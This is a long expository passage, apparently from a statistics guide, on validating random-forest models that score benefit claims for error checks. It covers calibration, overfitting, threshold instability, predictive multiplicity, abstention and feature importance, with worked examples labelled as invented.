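The out-of-bag error is the first check because it takes almost no extra computation, and the office can use it while still choosing settings. Once the office has used it to pick the best of many forests, the chosen forest's out-of-bag error understates its error on new data.

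The next check is a held-out sample, which the office sets aside before any modelling and uses once, at the end. All of a person's claims should be either in this sample or in the training data, not split between them. The sample's size limits how precisely it can estimate the error rate. With 400 held-out claims and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be from 16% to 24%. A random held-out sample does not reveal leaks of future information or changes over time, because it comes from the same export and the same years as the training data.

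To account for changes over time, the office can train the forest on claims up to the end of one year and test it on the next year's. Durham police in England had a random forest whose accuracy dropped on later cases. This test can still miss a leak if the office exports both years together, so the safest version is to score claims as they arrive, store the scores without acting on them, and compare them with the outcomes afterwards. The office also needs to check some claims at random, because checking only high-scoring claims would not show how many errors it missed among the rest.

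The last check is whether the forest is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed frequencies. If it is, about 60% of the claims that score 0.6 contain errors. The figures below are for an invented example of 1,000 randomly checked claims in a later year.

| Score | Claims | Average score | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
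| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The forest ranks the groups correctly, so it would still help the office decide which claims to check first. But most claims scored between 0.5 and 0.8 are clean, so a letter telling one of these claimants that their claim had a 62% chance of an error would be false. Sampling error does not explain the gap between the scores and the observed error rates, since the standard error for 200 claims is about 3.5 percentage points. The office can correct the scores by replacing each one with the error rate observed among claims with similar scores, and should then test the corrected scores on other claims.

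Boosted models need this check at least as much. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) points to examples in which AdaBoost's implied probabilities go to 0 and 1, even though it classifies cases extremely well.

### Whether a forest can overfit

A random forest of any size may have fitted noise. Breiman concluded that adding trees does not cause overfitting, which is a weaker claim than the common one that random forests cannot overfit.

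Wyner and colleagues give a clear example of overfitting, although they use it to show how little forests overfit. They spread 400 points over a square and labelled 80 of them −1 at random and the rest +1. Position has nothing to do with the label, so the best rule is to predict +1 everywhere. A forest of 500 trees did so on 94% of the square, compared with 87% for AdaBoost and 79% for a nearest-neighbour rule. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that a pruned tree would get the whole square right. The forest is wrong on the remaining 6%, in small patches around the −1 points. More trees would not remove these patches, because each −1 point is in about 63% of the resamples, so most trees predict −1 immediately around it.

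Larger leaves would shrink such patches, but they don't always improve a forest. In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) grew forests on 500 simulated cases with different limits on the number of leaves per tree. Trees with 100, 200 and 500 leaves fitted the training data very differently, yet the forests had almost the same error on new cases.

Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, tried smaller trees in bagging at ten signal-to-noise ratios between 0.042 and 6. This ratio is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. The variables can explain about 5% of the variation in outcomes at a ratio of 0.05, half at 1, and about 86% at 6. The smaller trees did not reduce the error at any ratio, but Liu and Mazumder had chosen their size to match the flexibility of a random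 forest, and a different size might have done better. An office with noisy outcomes should therefore try several minimum leaf sizes instead of trusting the default or assuming that smaller trees are safer.

### Why forests beat single trees

Researchers still disagree about why forests predict better than single trees. The answer matters to anyone building a model because each explanation implies different conditions under which a forest will outperform a single tree.

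The standard explanation, from the 2009 textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, is that the improvement from averaging trees is "solely a result of variance reduction" (quoted in Chen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*). Averaging leaves the trees' bias unchanged, so only the variance can fall.

This is correct, but it compares a forest with one of its own randomised trees. An office would compare the forest with an ordinary pruned tree or with bagging, whose bias may differ. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that randomising a tree typically raises its variance and usually its bias too, though the bias often rises less. On this account, a forest is more accurate when averaging removes more error than randomising adds.

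Wyner and colleagues emphasize deep trees, because a tree that fits every training case can confine the effect of a wrong label to a thin strip. The strips differ from tree to tree, so the vote shrinks them further. In a model with a few large groups, one wrong label can move a boundary that affects many people. They tested this on 1,000 points in a square, where 90% of the points inside a circle had one label and 90% of those outside had the other. The best possible rule has an error of 10%. A forest of 500 trees and AdaBoost both had an error of about 13%, compared with 18% for a pruned tree and 20% for the nearest-neighbour rule. The pruned tree was too small to trace the circle and approximated it with a rectangle.

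Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, object that this explanation would apply equally well to bagging, so it cannot show what the random choice of variables adds. They also point out that a forest predicting numerical outcomes does not fit its training data exactly, because each case is missing from about 37% of the resamples. Their own explanation is that the random choice acts as regularisation, a deliberate limit on how closely a model can follow its training data. They measure this with the degrees of freedom,

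df = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(prediction for case i, outcome of case i),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the training cases. The number is high if a random change in one person's outcome strongly moves the model's prediction for that same person. In their simulations, offering fewer variables per split lowered it at every tree size.

If Mentch and Zhou are right, choosing variables at random should help most when the signal is weak. They compared bagging with forests that chose each split from a random third of the variables, at ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. One simulation used a linear formula with 500 cases and 100 variables, of which five affected the outcome. The other three used a curved formula with five variables and had 200, 500 and 10,000 cases. They repeated each comparison 500 times. The forest's advantage shrank as the signal got stronger, and bagging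 eventually overtook it in all four simulations.

They then added noise to the outcomes in 15 real data sets, with a variance of up to half that of the original outcomes. The forest's advantage over bagging grew with the noise, apart from small initial dips on two data sets. None of this compares a forest with a single tree, so it explains the benefit of choosing variables at random but not the benefit of averaging.

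### A forest as a weighted average of past cases

Curth and colleagues start from a different description of the same model. A tree's score for a new claimant is the average outcome in one leaf, so the forest's score is a weighted average of past outcomes:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) × yᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = (1/B) × Σ [1/(size of x's leaf in tree b) if case i is in that leaf, otherwise 0].

Here x is the new claimant, yᵢ is 1 if past claim i was faulty and 0 if not, and the sum in the second formula runs over the B trees. A case counts once for each time it appears in a resample.

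Suppose a forest has three trees, and a new claimant lands in a leaf with past claims A and B in the first tree, A alone in the second, and A and C in the third. Claim A gets a weight of (1/2 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. If A and C were faulty and B was clean, the score is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives the effective number of past claims behind the score, which is 1/(4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36) = 2, so the score is only about as steady as an average of two claims even though it depends on three.

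A forest can give scores that none of its trees can, as an even smaller example shows. The office has two past claims: a faulty one from a 30-year-old who had not been in touch for a year, and a clean one from a 50-year-old who had been in touch the month before. A split on age and a split on contact separate them equally well, so the program picks one at random. Now a 30-year-old who was in touch last month applies. The age tree gives a score of 1, the contact tree gives 0, and their average is 0.5. A single tree grown on these two claims until its leaves are pure cannot give 0.5, because each leaf contains only one claim. The forest smooths scores most where the data fit more than one answer. When a new claimant resembles one of the two past claimants on both variables, the trees agree and the average stays at 1 or 0.

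Curth and colleagues distinguish three effects of averaging. It reduces the influence of noise in individual outcomes, makes the result depend less on which of many equally well-fitting trees the program happened to grow, and allows predictions that no single tree could represent. They regard the last effect as a reduction in bias, by which they mean how far the best model of a given kind is from the truth. Hastie and colleagues define bias by the average prediction, which is the same for a tree and its forest, so the apparent disagreement comes at least partly from the different definitions.

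To separate the effects, Curth and colleagues simulated 500 training and 500 test cases with five variables, at several noise levels. Forests had a lower error than single trees on new cases even without noise, so noise reduction cannot be the whole explanation. In another noise-free test, they grew 50 versions of each model on the same data, changing only the random draws, and used the test outcomes to pick the best version. The best forest was much closer to the truth than the best single tree, provided the trees chose from a random subset of variables. The forests also varied less around their best version than the trees did. The best of 50 random trees is not the best possible tree, so the experiment may overstate the limits of what a single tree can represent. However, the researchers found the same pattern on real data sets.

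Their simulations also show why degrees of freedom are an incomplete explanation. As they added trees, the degrees of freedom stayed the same, but the error on new cases fell. The effective number of past cases behind each new prediction also rose, which fits the improvement better.

### Whether choosing variables at random reduces bias

Breiman suspected in 2001 that forests also reduce bias, but he could not say how. Liu and Mazumder propose a mechanism based on the greedy search. Suppose errors are common among claimants aged 60 to 62, who often confuse two pension forms, and rare among those slightly younger or older. A tree needs two splits to isolate this group, and either alone gains little, so the search keeps choosing other variables until the groups are small. If the program sometimes withholds those other variables, the search has to split on age earlier and can find the pattern.

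They simulated such a band, affecting 5% of cases, with 500 training cases and a signal-to-noise ratio of 6. On new cases, bagging had a squared error of 0.046 and the forest had 0.029, which is 37% lower. When they added two hidden bands to the curved formula that Mentch and Zhou had used, the earlier result reversed, and the forest's advantage grew with the strength of the signal.

*When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) repeated the main simulations from both sides of the dispute. For each setting, they grew models on 500 training sets and tested them on 10,000 cases. The forest had one randomly chosen variable available at each split. The table shows the percentage by which bagging's squared error exceeded the forest's, so a negative number means that bagging was better.

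| Simulated data | Ratio 0.05 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, 100 cases | 5.7 | 1.1 | −6.3 |
| Curved formula, 200 cases | 4.2 | 0.0 | −16.3 |
| Hidden band, 500 cases | 2.7 | 6.2 | 37.2 |

The percentages in the first column look small because most of the error there is noise that no model can remove. Excluding that noise, the forest's error on the linear data was about 40% lower than bagging's. With a strong signal, the random choice still cut the variance on the linear data from 0.45 to 0.21, but squared bias rose by more, from 0.93 to 1.32. On the hidden band, squared bias fell from 0.013 to 0.006. The 37.2 in the table is a percentage of the forest's error, so by Liu and Mazumder's measure the reduction is 27%, less than they found.

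Revelas and colleagues' results thus support each side on a different kind of data. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) reports that, in simulations with trees of a fixed depth, the forest had both lower squared bias and lower variance than a single tree, which agrees with Liu and Mazumder's results.

Mathematical support is more limited. Chen and colleagues studied forward selection, which builds a linear formula by adding one variable at a time. This resembles the greedy search in a tree, but their proofs do not cover trees. They prove that, for uncorrelated variables and under certain conditions, choosing variables from random subsets and averaging the results can improve the fit without raising the degrees of freedom. They also show that offering fewer variables does not always lower the degrees of freedom, so the comparison with ordinary regularisation is imperfect.

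### When a forest gains little

A forest improves little on a pruned tree when a few splits capture the whole pattern, or when the tree is already close to the lowest achievable error, as Breiman suspected of the diabetes data. The distance between new and past cases also matters. Curth and colleagues moved their test cases away from the training cases in small steps, without adding noise. When the test cases were identical to the training cases, single trees and forests did equally well, because both reproduced the known outcomes. The forest did better at moderate distances, and the gap narrowed again when the test cases were so far away that the training data told neither model much about them. An office that extends its forest to a new group of claimants should therefore not count on the advantage it measured on the old group.

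Choosing variables at random for each split can raise or lower the error, depending on how many variables are useless. Revelas and colleagues held the signal-to-noise ratio at 1, used 250 training cases, and offered a third of the variables at each split. For the linear formula, with five useful variables and one useless one, bagging's error was 0.9% larger than the forest's. With 55 useless variables, it was 1.9% smaller, because many splits in the forest had few useful variables to choose from.

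Extreme values raised the forest's error relative to bagging's. When the researchers drew the variables of the curved formula from a bell curve instead of spreading them evenly over a fixed range, bagging's error went from about equal to the forest's to 12% below it. The forest's extra error was concentrated in cases with extreme values of one variable. In a benefit office, these might be the few claimants with very high savings.

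Correlation between variables helps the forest, because a tree that cannot use the best variable can use a similar one. When all variables in the linear formula had a correlation of 0.5, the forest still had a slightly lower error than bagging, even with 55 useless variables. At a correlation of 1, the two methods had the same error, because every variable carried the same information.

These results all come from simulations, and an office cannot know its own signal-to-noise ratio exactly. But it can compare a forest, a bagged version that offers every variable at each split, and a pruned tree on the same later-period claims. If the forest's lead over the tree is no larger than the sampling error of that comparison, the office has no evidence that it needs the forest.

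## Thresholds and chance after averaging

The office's single tree treated a 35-year-old and a 36-year-old differently because of a gap in a sample of 20 claims, and correcting one record changed its root. Averaging many trees makes scores less sensitive to such accidents, which is a reason to prefer a forest besides accuracy. But the office still has to decide from each score whether to check a claim, and that step brings back some of the arbitrariness.

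### How averaging softens a split

A split puts a claimant on one side of a threshold or the other, however uncertain the threshold is. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, showed that bagging replaces this hard yes/no answer with one that changes gradually around the threshold.

The simplest case is a cutoff applied to an average, without a tree. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if the average age in a sample of claimants is at most 40 and 0 otherwise, and the true average is exactly 40. About half of all samples then give 1 and half give 0, so the output has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Larger samples do not reduce this variance, because their averages still fall on either side of 40 equally often.

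Bagging draws many resamples from the one sample and averages the rule's outputs, which gives the share of resamples with an average age of at most 40. The resamples' averages scatter around the sample's average about as widely as sample averages scatter around the true one. If the sample's average is one standard error below 40, about 84% of resamples give 1, so the bagged output is 0.84. If it is one standard error above 40, the output is 0.16. In general, the output is

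Φ(−Z),

where Z is the distance of the sample's average from 40 in standard errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since Z is itself roughly standard normal, Φ(−Z) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A quantity spread evenly over that range has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. Bagging therefore leaves the average output unchanged and cuts its variance to a third.

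The gain is largest in that case and shrinks as the rule's threshold moves away from the true average. Beyond about 2.3 standard errors, bagging makes the squared error slightly larger. At three standard errors, the hard rule is already reliable, giving 1 in 99.9% of samples, and bagging adds error by lowering the average output to 0.983.

Bagging also does little for methods whose predictions have no jumps. Bühlmann and Yu examined MARS, which fits straight lines that meet at estimated points, so its predictions change slope at those points rather than jumping as a tree's do. They found that bagging gave an almost negligible improvement.

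In a simulation of trees with a single split, the outcome rose in a straight line with one variable. With 100 cases, bagging cut the squared error around the average one-split tree by 56%, from 0.076 to 0.033. With 10 cases, it cut the error by 30%, from 0.244 to 0.172. The smaller sample is relevant to deep trees, whose lower splits often have only about ten cases. Averaging trees grown on random halves of the data, a form of subagging (short for subsample aggregating), did about as well as bagging. These figures exclude the error from fitting a step to a straight line.

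### How slowly a threshold settles

The estimate of a threshold becomes more precise with more data, but slowly. Bühlmann and Yu proved that the typical error of an estimated split point shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of cases. The error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). To halve the error, the office needs four times as many claims for an average but eight times as many for a split point.

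The rate is slow because the exact position of the threshold hardly affects the fit. Moving the threshold a small distance t from its best position worsens the fit by an amount proportional to t². The data can distinguish the two positions only through the cases that lie between them, and the noise in that comparison is proportional to √(t/n). The estimate can therefore drift until the loss is about as large as the noise:

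t² ≈ √(t/n), so t^(3/2) ≈ n^(−1/2), and t ≈ n^(−1/3).

This assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the variable. If the error rate jumps at the pension age, the loss grows in proportion to t instead of t², and the same reasoning gives an error in the threshold proportional to 1/n. Thresholds where the outcome has no real jump, such as the office's 35.5 years, therefore stay uncertain longest.

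Every such split has a band around it in which predictions are unstable, with a width proportional to n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. Averaging helps large trees more than small ones because large trees have more of these bands. The ordinary bootstrap does not correctly reproduce the uncertainty of a split point, so Bühlmann and Yu proved their results for subagging instead of bagging. When each tree is fitted to a random half of the data, subagging reduces the variance at the most unstable point by at least half in large samples.

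Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2024), in *When does Subagging Work?*, compared single trees with subagged ones in simulations where all the variables were available at every split. When all the trees had the same number of splits, averaging always lowered the squared error, and it helped most when there were many splits. However, a single tree of the best size could have a lower error than an average of large trees. When each method used its own best size, averaging had the lower error.

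This goes against the common practice of growing trees as deep as possible and relying on averaging to remove the variance. The best number of splits grew roughly in proportion to the number of cases, so the researchers suggest using cross-validation to find the best size for a single tree, then calculating the size for the ensemble from it. Averaging also improved trees that they had made stable by requiring enough cases in every leaf, though unstable trees gain more.

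### The jump at the cut-off

Suppose a tree scores claimants under 27 at 0.30 and everyone else at 0.10. In a forest, different resamples put this threshold at different ages. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the thresholds be spread evenly from 24 to 30, and let every tree use the same two scores. At age a, the share of trees with a threshold above a is (30 − a)/6, so the forest's score between 24 and 30 is

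0.10 + 0.20 × (30 − a)/6.

The office checks every claimant who scores above 0.20.

| Age (invented example) | Score from one tree | Score from the forest | Checked under either model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.300 | Yes |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.233 | Yes |
| One day before turning 27 | 0.30 | 0.2001 | Yes |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.200 | No |
| 28 | 0.10 | 0.167 | No |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.100 | No |

Turning 27 lowers the tree's score by 0.20 and the forest's by less than 0.0001. The forest's score is smoother, but both models lead to the same decision at every age. With either one, the office checks a claimant the day before their 27th birthday but not on the day itself.

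From a forest score of 0.2001, the office can still see that the case is close, whereas the tree gives the same claimant 0.30. The forest also lets the office choose the age at which checks stop. With the tree, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.30 puts that age at 27, but with the forest a cut-off of 0.22 moves it to 26.4. In a forest with more variables, checks stop at different ages for different people. If a missing payslip adds 0.03 to the score, claimants with no payslip stop being checked at 27.9 instead of 27.

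Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, make the same point for classification in general. Averaging guarantees that removing one training case at random will rarely change a score by much, but even a tiny change can flip the label the model picks. They trained a small neural network on 60,000 images of clothing in ten categories, then retrained it 500 times, each time without a different image, and counted how often the predicted label changed for each of 10,000 test images. For the least stable test image, the label changed in every retraining. When they averaged over 1,000 random half-samples, far fewer images had unstable labels, but the label of the worst one still changed in 96.6% of the comparisons.

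Their remedy is a rule that returns more than one label when the scores are close. In the experiment, the rule combined with averaging never gave two contradictory answers, meaning two answers with no label in common. It returned an average of 1.018 labels per image and gave the correct label alone for 88.6% of images, compared with 89.3% for averaging without the rule.

With two outcomes and a cut-off of 0.5, the same setting would return both labels for scores between about 0.482 and 0.518. Soloff and colleagues also prove a limit on how often removing one training case can lead to a contradictory answer. For two outcomes and an average over all possible half-samples, that limit is

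1 / [2ε²(n − 1)],

where ε sets the width of the band and was 0.05 in the experiment. With 1,000 past claims the limit is 20%, which is not very reassuring, but with 10,000 it is 2%. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. In return, the office must decide what to do with a claimant whose result is both "check" and "do not check".

### Chance from the seed and chance from the sample

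Chance affects a forest in two ways. It influences which past claims end up in the training data, and it also affects how the trees grow, because the program makes random draws that depend on the seed, a number that starts the random number generator. Adding trees reduces the effect of the random draws toward zero, but it does not remove the effect of chance in the training data.

Suppose 52% of all possible trees grown from the office's data would vote for a check on a claimant, and the cut-off is 50%. In a forest of B trees, the vote share has a standard deviation of √(0.52 × 0.48/B). With 500 trees this is 0.022, so the cut-off is 0.9 standard deviations away. About 18% of reruns with a new seed would put the claimant below it, and two reruns would disagree about 30% of the time. With 5,000 trees the standard deviation is 0.007, and about 0.2% of reruns would put the claimant below the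 cut-off. The same reliability takes many more trees for people closer to the cut-off, about 80,000 for a claimant at 50.5%.

The office could instead fix the seed so that every rerun gives the same result. An auditor could then reproduce the decision, but it would be just as arbitrary, because any other seed would have been equally valid. With 500 trees, the claimant would have been spared under about 18% of seeds.

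The figure of 52% also depends on the sample of past claims. Suppose it would vary around 52% from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows how often the claimant would then fall below the cut-off.

| Number of trees (invented example) | New seed, same past claims | New seed and new past claims |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 35% |
| No limit | 0% | 34% |

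The last column barely changes because adding trees cannot reduce a forest's variance below a certain level. A very large forest gives this claimant the same answer on every rerun, but about a third of the samples the office might have had would have led to the opposite one.

*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes between arbitrariness caused by a practitioner's choice of procedure and arbitrariness caused by circumstances outside the practitioner's control, such as random sampling in data collection. It also raises the question of whether the usual techniques resolve disagreement between models or only hide it. A large forest can hide this disagreement, because the office cannot learn from the score or a rerun what another sample would have produced.

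### Multiplicity and self-consistency

Multiplicity means that many models are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. The outcome for a person may therefore depend on which of these models the authority happened to build. If no single model is best, one could argue for picking a readable one.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this for each person with self-consistency, the probability that two models agree about that person when the same procedure trains them on different samples. To estimate it, they train B models on resamples of the data and count how many predict yes (B₁) and how many predict no (B₀):

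self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

With 101 models, a unanimous result gives 1, a split of 90 to 11 gives 0.80, and a split of 60 to 41 gives 0.51. The lowest possible value is about 0.5, where choosing one model at random is like tossing a coin to decide the outcome. The formula does not use the true outcome, so it measures agreement, not accuracy.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resamples of COMPAS, a US data set for predicting whether people will reoffend, and repeated this for ten divisions of the data into training and test sets. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that fewer than about 82% of the forests gave them the same prediction. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5, an almost even split. Averaging the trees within each forest had not removed this disagreement. On an older census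 data set for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

An analyst who changes only the seed will miss much of this. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure called the conflict ratio, which is the share of models on the minority side and runs from 0 to 0.5. The researchers tested it on artificial data in which half the points had random labels, so the true conflict ratio was 0.5 for those points and 0 for the rest. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only the settings and the seed. These trees behaved alike even where the labels were random, so the analysis greatly underestimated the conflict ratio. Using just 200 trees, each trained on 800 resampled points, gave estimates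 much closer to the true values.

The researchers found the same pattern in US survey data on employment, with 253 trees per method and 7,000 training cases. They found the fewest people with conflicting predictions when they trained the trees on one fixed sample. They found more with resampling, which gave results close to those from drawing 7,000 new people for every tree. They counted any tree within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy, 77.6%, as comparably good. This tolerance is generous, so some of the conflict may have come from less accurate trees.

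Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem, because it may have scored highest by chance. In the artificial data, no rule could be expected to classify more than about 75% of the points correctly, yet the best of the many trees scored 78.2% on the test set. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found something similar in medical imaging in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 neural networks, 50 for each combination of data set and network design. Each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In one group, trained on breast ultrasound images, accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points, but with only 156 test images, even that gap was too small to show that any network was really better. Across all the data sets, networks that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data, and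 vice versa.

The share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2% in a set of blood cell images to 50% in the breast ultrasound images. An image counts even if only one network disagreed, so on many of these images the networks were far from evenly split. But the networks in each group were all trained on the same data, so the figures leave out variation due to chance in the training sample. These results are for neural networks and do not carry over to forests, but an office can run the equivalent test by growing its forest on about 100 resamples of its past claims and counting how often each claimant's outcome changes.

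### Ensembles that abstain

A majority vote always produces an answer, even when the models are split 51 to 50. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when a person's self-consistency is below a chosen minimum. They set the minimum at 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree.

On the older census data, individual forests had an average error of 17%. The abstaining ensemble had an error of 8% on the people for whom it made a prediction, and would have had an error close to 40% on the rest. In a second version, each of the 101 models was a bagged ensemble. These models agreed more often, so the overall ensemble abstained less, but its error on the people for whom it made a prediction rose to 14%.

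Abstention can also affect groups differently. In the census data, the first version abstained more often on men, and the second narrowed the difference. Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining unevenly may be better than making less accurate and more arbitrary predictions for one group. They also report that large differences were uncommon in their data sets. On 244,107 mortgage records from New York, the first version cut the false negative rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for other applicants, but the gap grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

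Lockfisch and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an ensemble of two, five or ten networks made a prediction only if all its networks agreed. This generally made predictions more stable and more accurate, but left some patients without a prediction. The main exception was breast ultrasound, the smallest data set, where stability fell for two of the four network designs.

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) studied how many models such a system needs. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and drew smaller ensembles from these at random. Their test sends a case to a human reviewer if the ensemble's average score is too close to the cut-off, or if the models' scores change too much when the input changes slightly. The share of wrong predictions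 that were not sent for review was about 40% with a single model, 25% with three and 15% with all 100. Beyond about ten models, adding more made little difference.

Ten models may be enough for this purpose, but each has to be a complete model, which for the office means a forest grown on a different resample of the claims. The spread of votes among the trees of one forest is not a substitute, because individual trees vary much more than the forest's average does. A forest can have a vote share of 0.6 for a claimant and still give the same decision on nearly every resample.

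### Errors that every model shares

Even with 100 models, 15% of errors escaped review, because a prediction can be stable and wrong. In Lockfisch and colleagues' chest X-ray data, the ensembles agreed more often than single networks did, but the networks still made some of the same mistakes, which checking for agreement cannot reveal.

If the benefit office's staff never recognised a kind of error, its records list claims with that error as clean. Every resample repeats the mistake, and every forest gives those claims a low score. Their self-consistency is close to 1, so the ensemble never abstains on them. Only rechecking some low-scoring claims more carefully could reveal the problem.

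### The burden on reviewers

Abstention also creates work. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, forests would abstain on almost half of the people in the COMPAS data. At that rate, staff at an office with 10,000 claims a year would have to decide nearly 5,000 of them. Banerjee and colleagues capped the share of cases sent to reviewers at the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, or about 32% in the sentence task. Lowering the minimum self-consistency reduces the workload but increases the number of arbitrary predictions.

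It is also uncertain whether the reviewers will do better. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a reviewer always finds the right answer. That may be reasonable if the reviewer can ask the claimant for documents that the model never had. It is much less reasonable if the reviewer sees only the same records, since these are the cases in which the records are least informative. Two reviewers may also disagree, in which case the office would have replaced one kind of arbitrariness with another unless it also measures their consistency.

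At the benefit office, a high score already leads to a check by staff, so abstaining on uncertain cases and sending them all to a full check would have the same effect on claimants as scoring them above the cut-off. The office would need a lighter form of review, such as reading the file without contacting the claimant. This review would have its own boundary, since a claimant on whom 86 of 101 models agree would get it and one on whom 87 agree would not.

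Another option is to draw lots near the cut-off. In the example with thresholds from 24 to 30, the office could raise the chance of a check linearly from 0% at a score of 0.15 to 100% at a score of 0.25. A 26-year-old would then have an 83% chance of a check, a 27-year-old 50%, and a 28-year-old 17%. No single birthday would make much difference, but the office would have to tell some of the people it checks that a random draw had selected them.

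## Measuring which variables a forest relies on

A forest of 500 trees is too large to read, but the office can measure which variables it depends on. A feature importance measures how much a model, or its accuracy, depends on one variable. Programs print these numbers as a ranked list, which is easy to mistake for a list of reasons for the forest's predictions. Several calculations are called feature importance, and they can rank the same variables differently because they measure different things.

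### Four measures

The cheapest measure adds up the decreases in Gini impurity that the program already computed while growing the trees. Each decrease counts in proportion to the share of the training cases that reached the split:

impurity importance of variable j = (1/B) × Σ (cases at the split / all cases) × (decrease in impurity),

where the sum runs over every split on variable j in all B trees. In the office's first tree, the split on age applies to all 20 claims and earns age 0.08. Suppose the tree then splits the ten younger claimants on contact, and finds errors in 4 of the 5 long-silent claims and 2 of the 5 others. The impurity falls from 0.48 to 0.40, and because only half of all claims reach this split, contact earns 0.04. The total shows what the forest used to fit its training data, including any splits that fitted noise.

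Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with the random forest in 2001, measures what the accuracy of the finished forest needs. The office measures the forest's error, shuffles one column so that each claimant gets somebody else's age, sends the altered records down the same trees, and measures the error again:

permutation importance of variable j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the real data.

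The office should use out-of-bag or held-out claims for this, because using the training claims would again give credit to variables that only helped the forest overfit. It should also average the result over several shuffles.

Conditional shuffling uses the same formula, but gives each claimant only values that are plausible for the rest of their record. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues introduced a version for forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). A simple approximation is to group claimants who are alike on the related variables and shuffle only within each group. The result measures how much a variable adds to the forest's accuracy beyond what the related variables already provide.

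The office can also delete the column, grow a new forest, and subtract the old forest's error from the new one's. The new forest can learn to use the remaining variables instead, so the difference shows whether the deleted variable carries information about the outcome that the others lack. This method requires growing a new forest for each variable tested.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) worked out what these last three measures give for a linear formula fitted by least squares. The table shows the resulting increases in average squared error for two variables, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1.

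| Correlation of the two variables | Shuffle one | Shuffle one conditionally | Retrain without one | Retrain without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

Shuffling a variable reduces accuracy more than retraining without it, even when the variables are uncorrelated, because a wrong value misleads the model, whereas a model trained without the variable uses the average instead. At a correlation of 0.9, each variable's importance is as high as before when measured by shuffling, but nearly zero when measured by retraining. Both results are correct, because the formula uses both variables and the office could delete either one with little loss of accuracy. For the same reason, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls it "not outright wrong" when a variable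 with no effect of its own scores high because it is correlated with one that has an effect.

None of the four measures shows whether a variable causes the outcome. Time since last contact may predict errors because people who struggle with forms also avoid calling the office. If the office wrote to every silent claimant and they replied, time since last contact would drop to zero, but the errors on their forms would remain.

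### Variables with many possible thresholds

Impurity importance is biased towards variables that can be split in many ways, because each possible split is another chance to separate the office's claims by luck. Age has 19 possible thresholds, whereas "payslip missing" allows only one split. A variable with 20 unordered categories, such as district, allows 524,287 splits, the number of ways to divide 20 categories into two groups.

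Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested impurity importance with five variables unrelated to the outcome. One was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They grew forests on 120 cases and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. All five variables should have scored equally, but impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories.

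Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five, as it should. But the scores of the 20-category variable varied the most from run to run, so an analyst with a single data set could easily have found it important. Strobl and colleagues traced these problems to the way trees choose their splits and to sampling with replacement. They recommend using a different kind of tree, which chooses its splitting variables without this bias, and growing it on subsamples drawn without replacement. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a corrected impurity measure that is almost as fast to compute as the original and does not depend on the number of categories.

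The office can check for this bias by adding a column of random numbers before training. If the random column gets a higher impurity score than some of the real yes/no variables, the ranking partly reflects how many thresholds each variable can be split at.

### Near-duplicates

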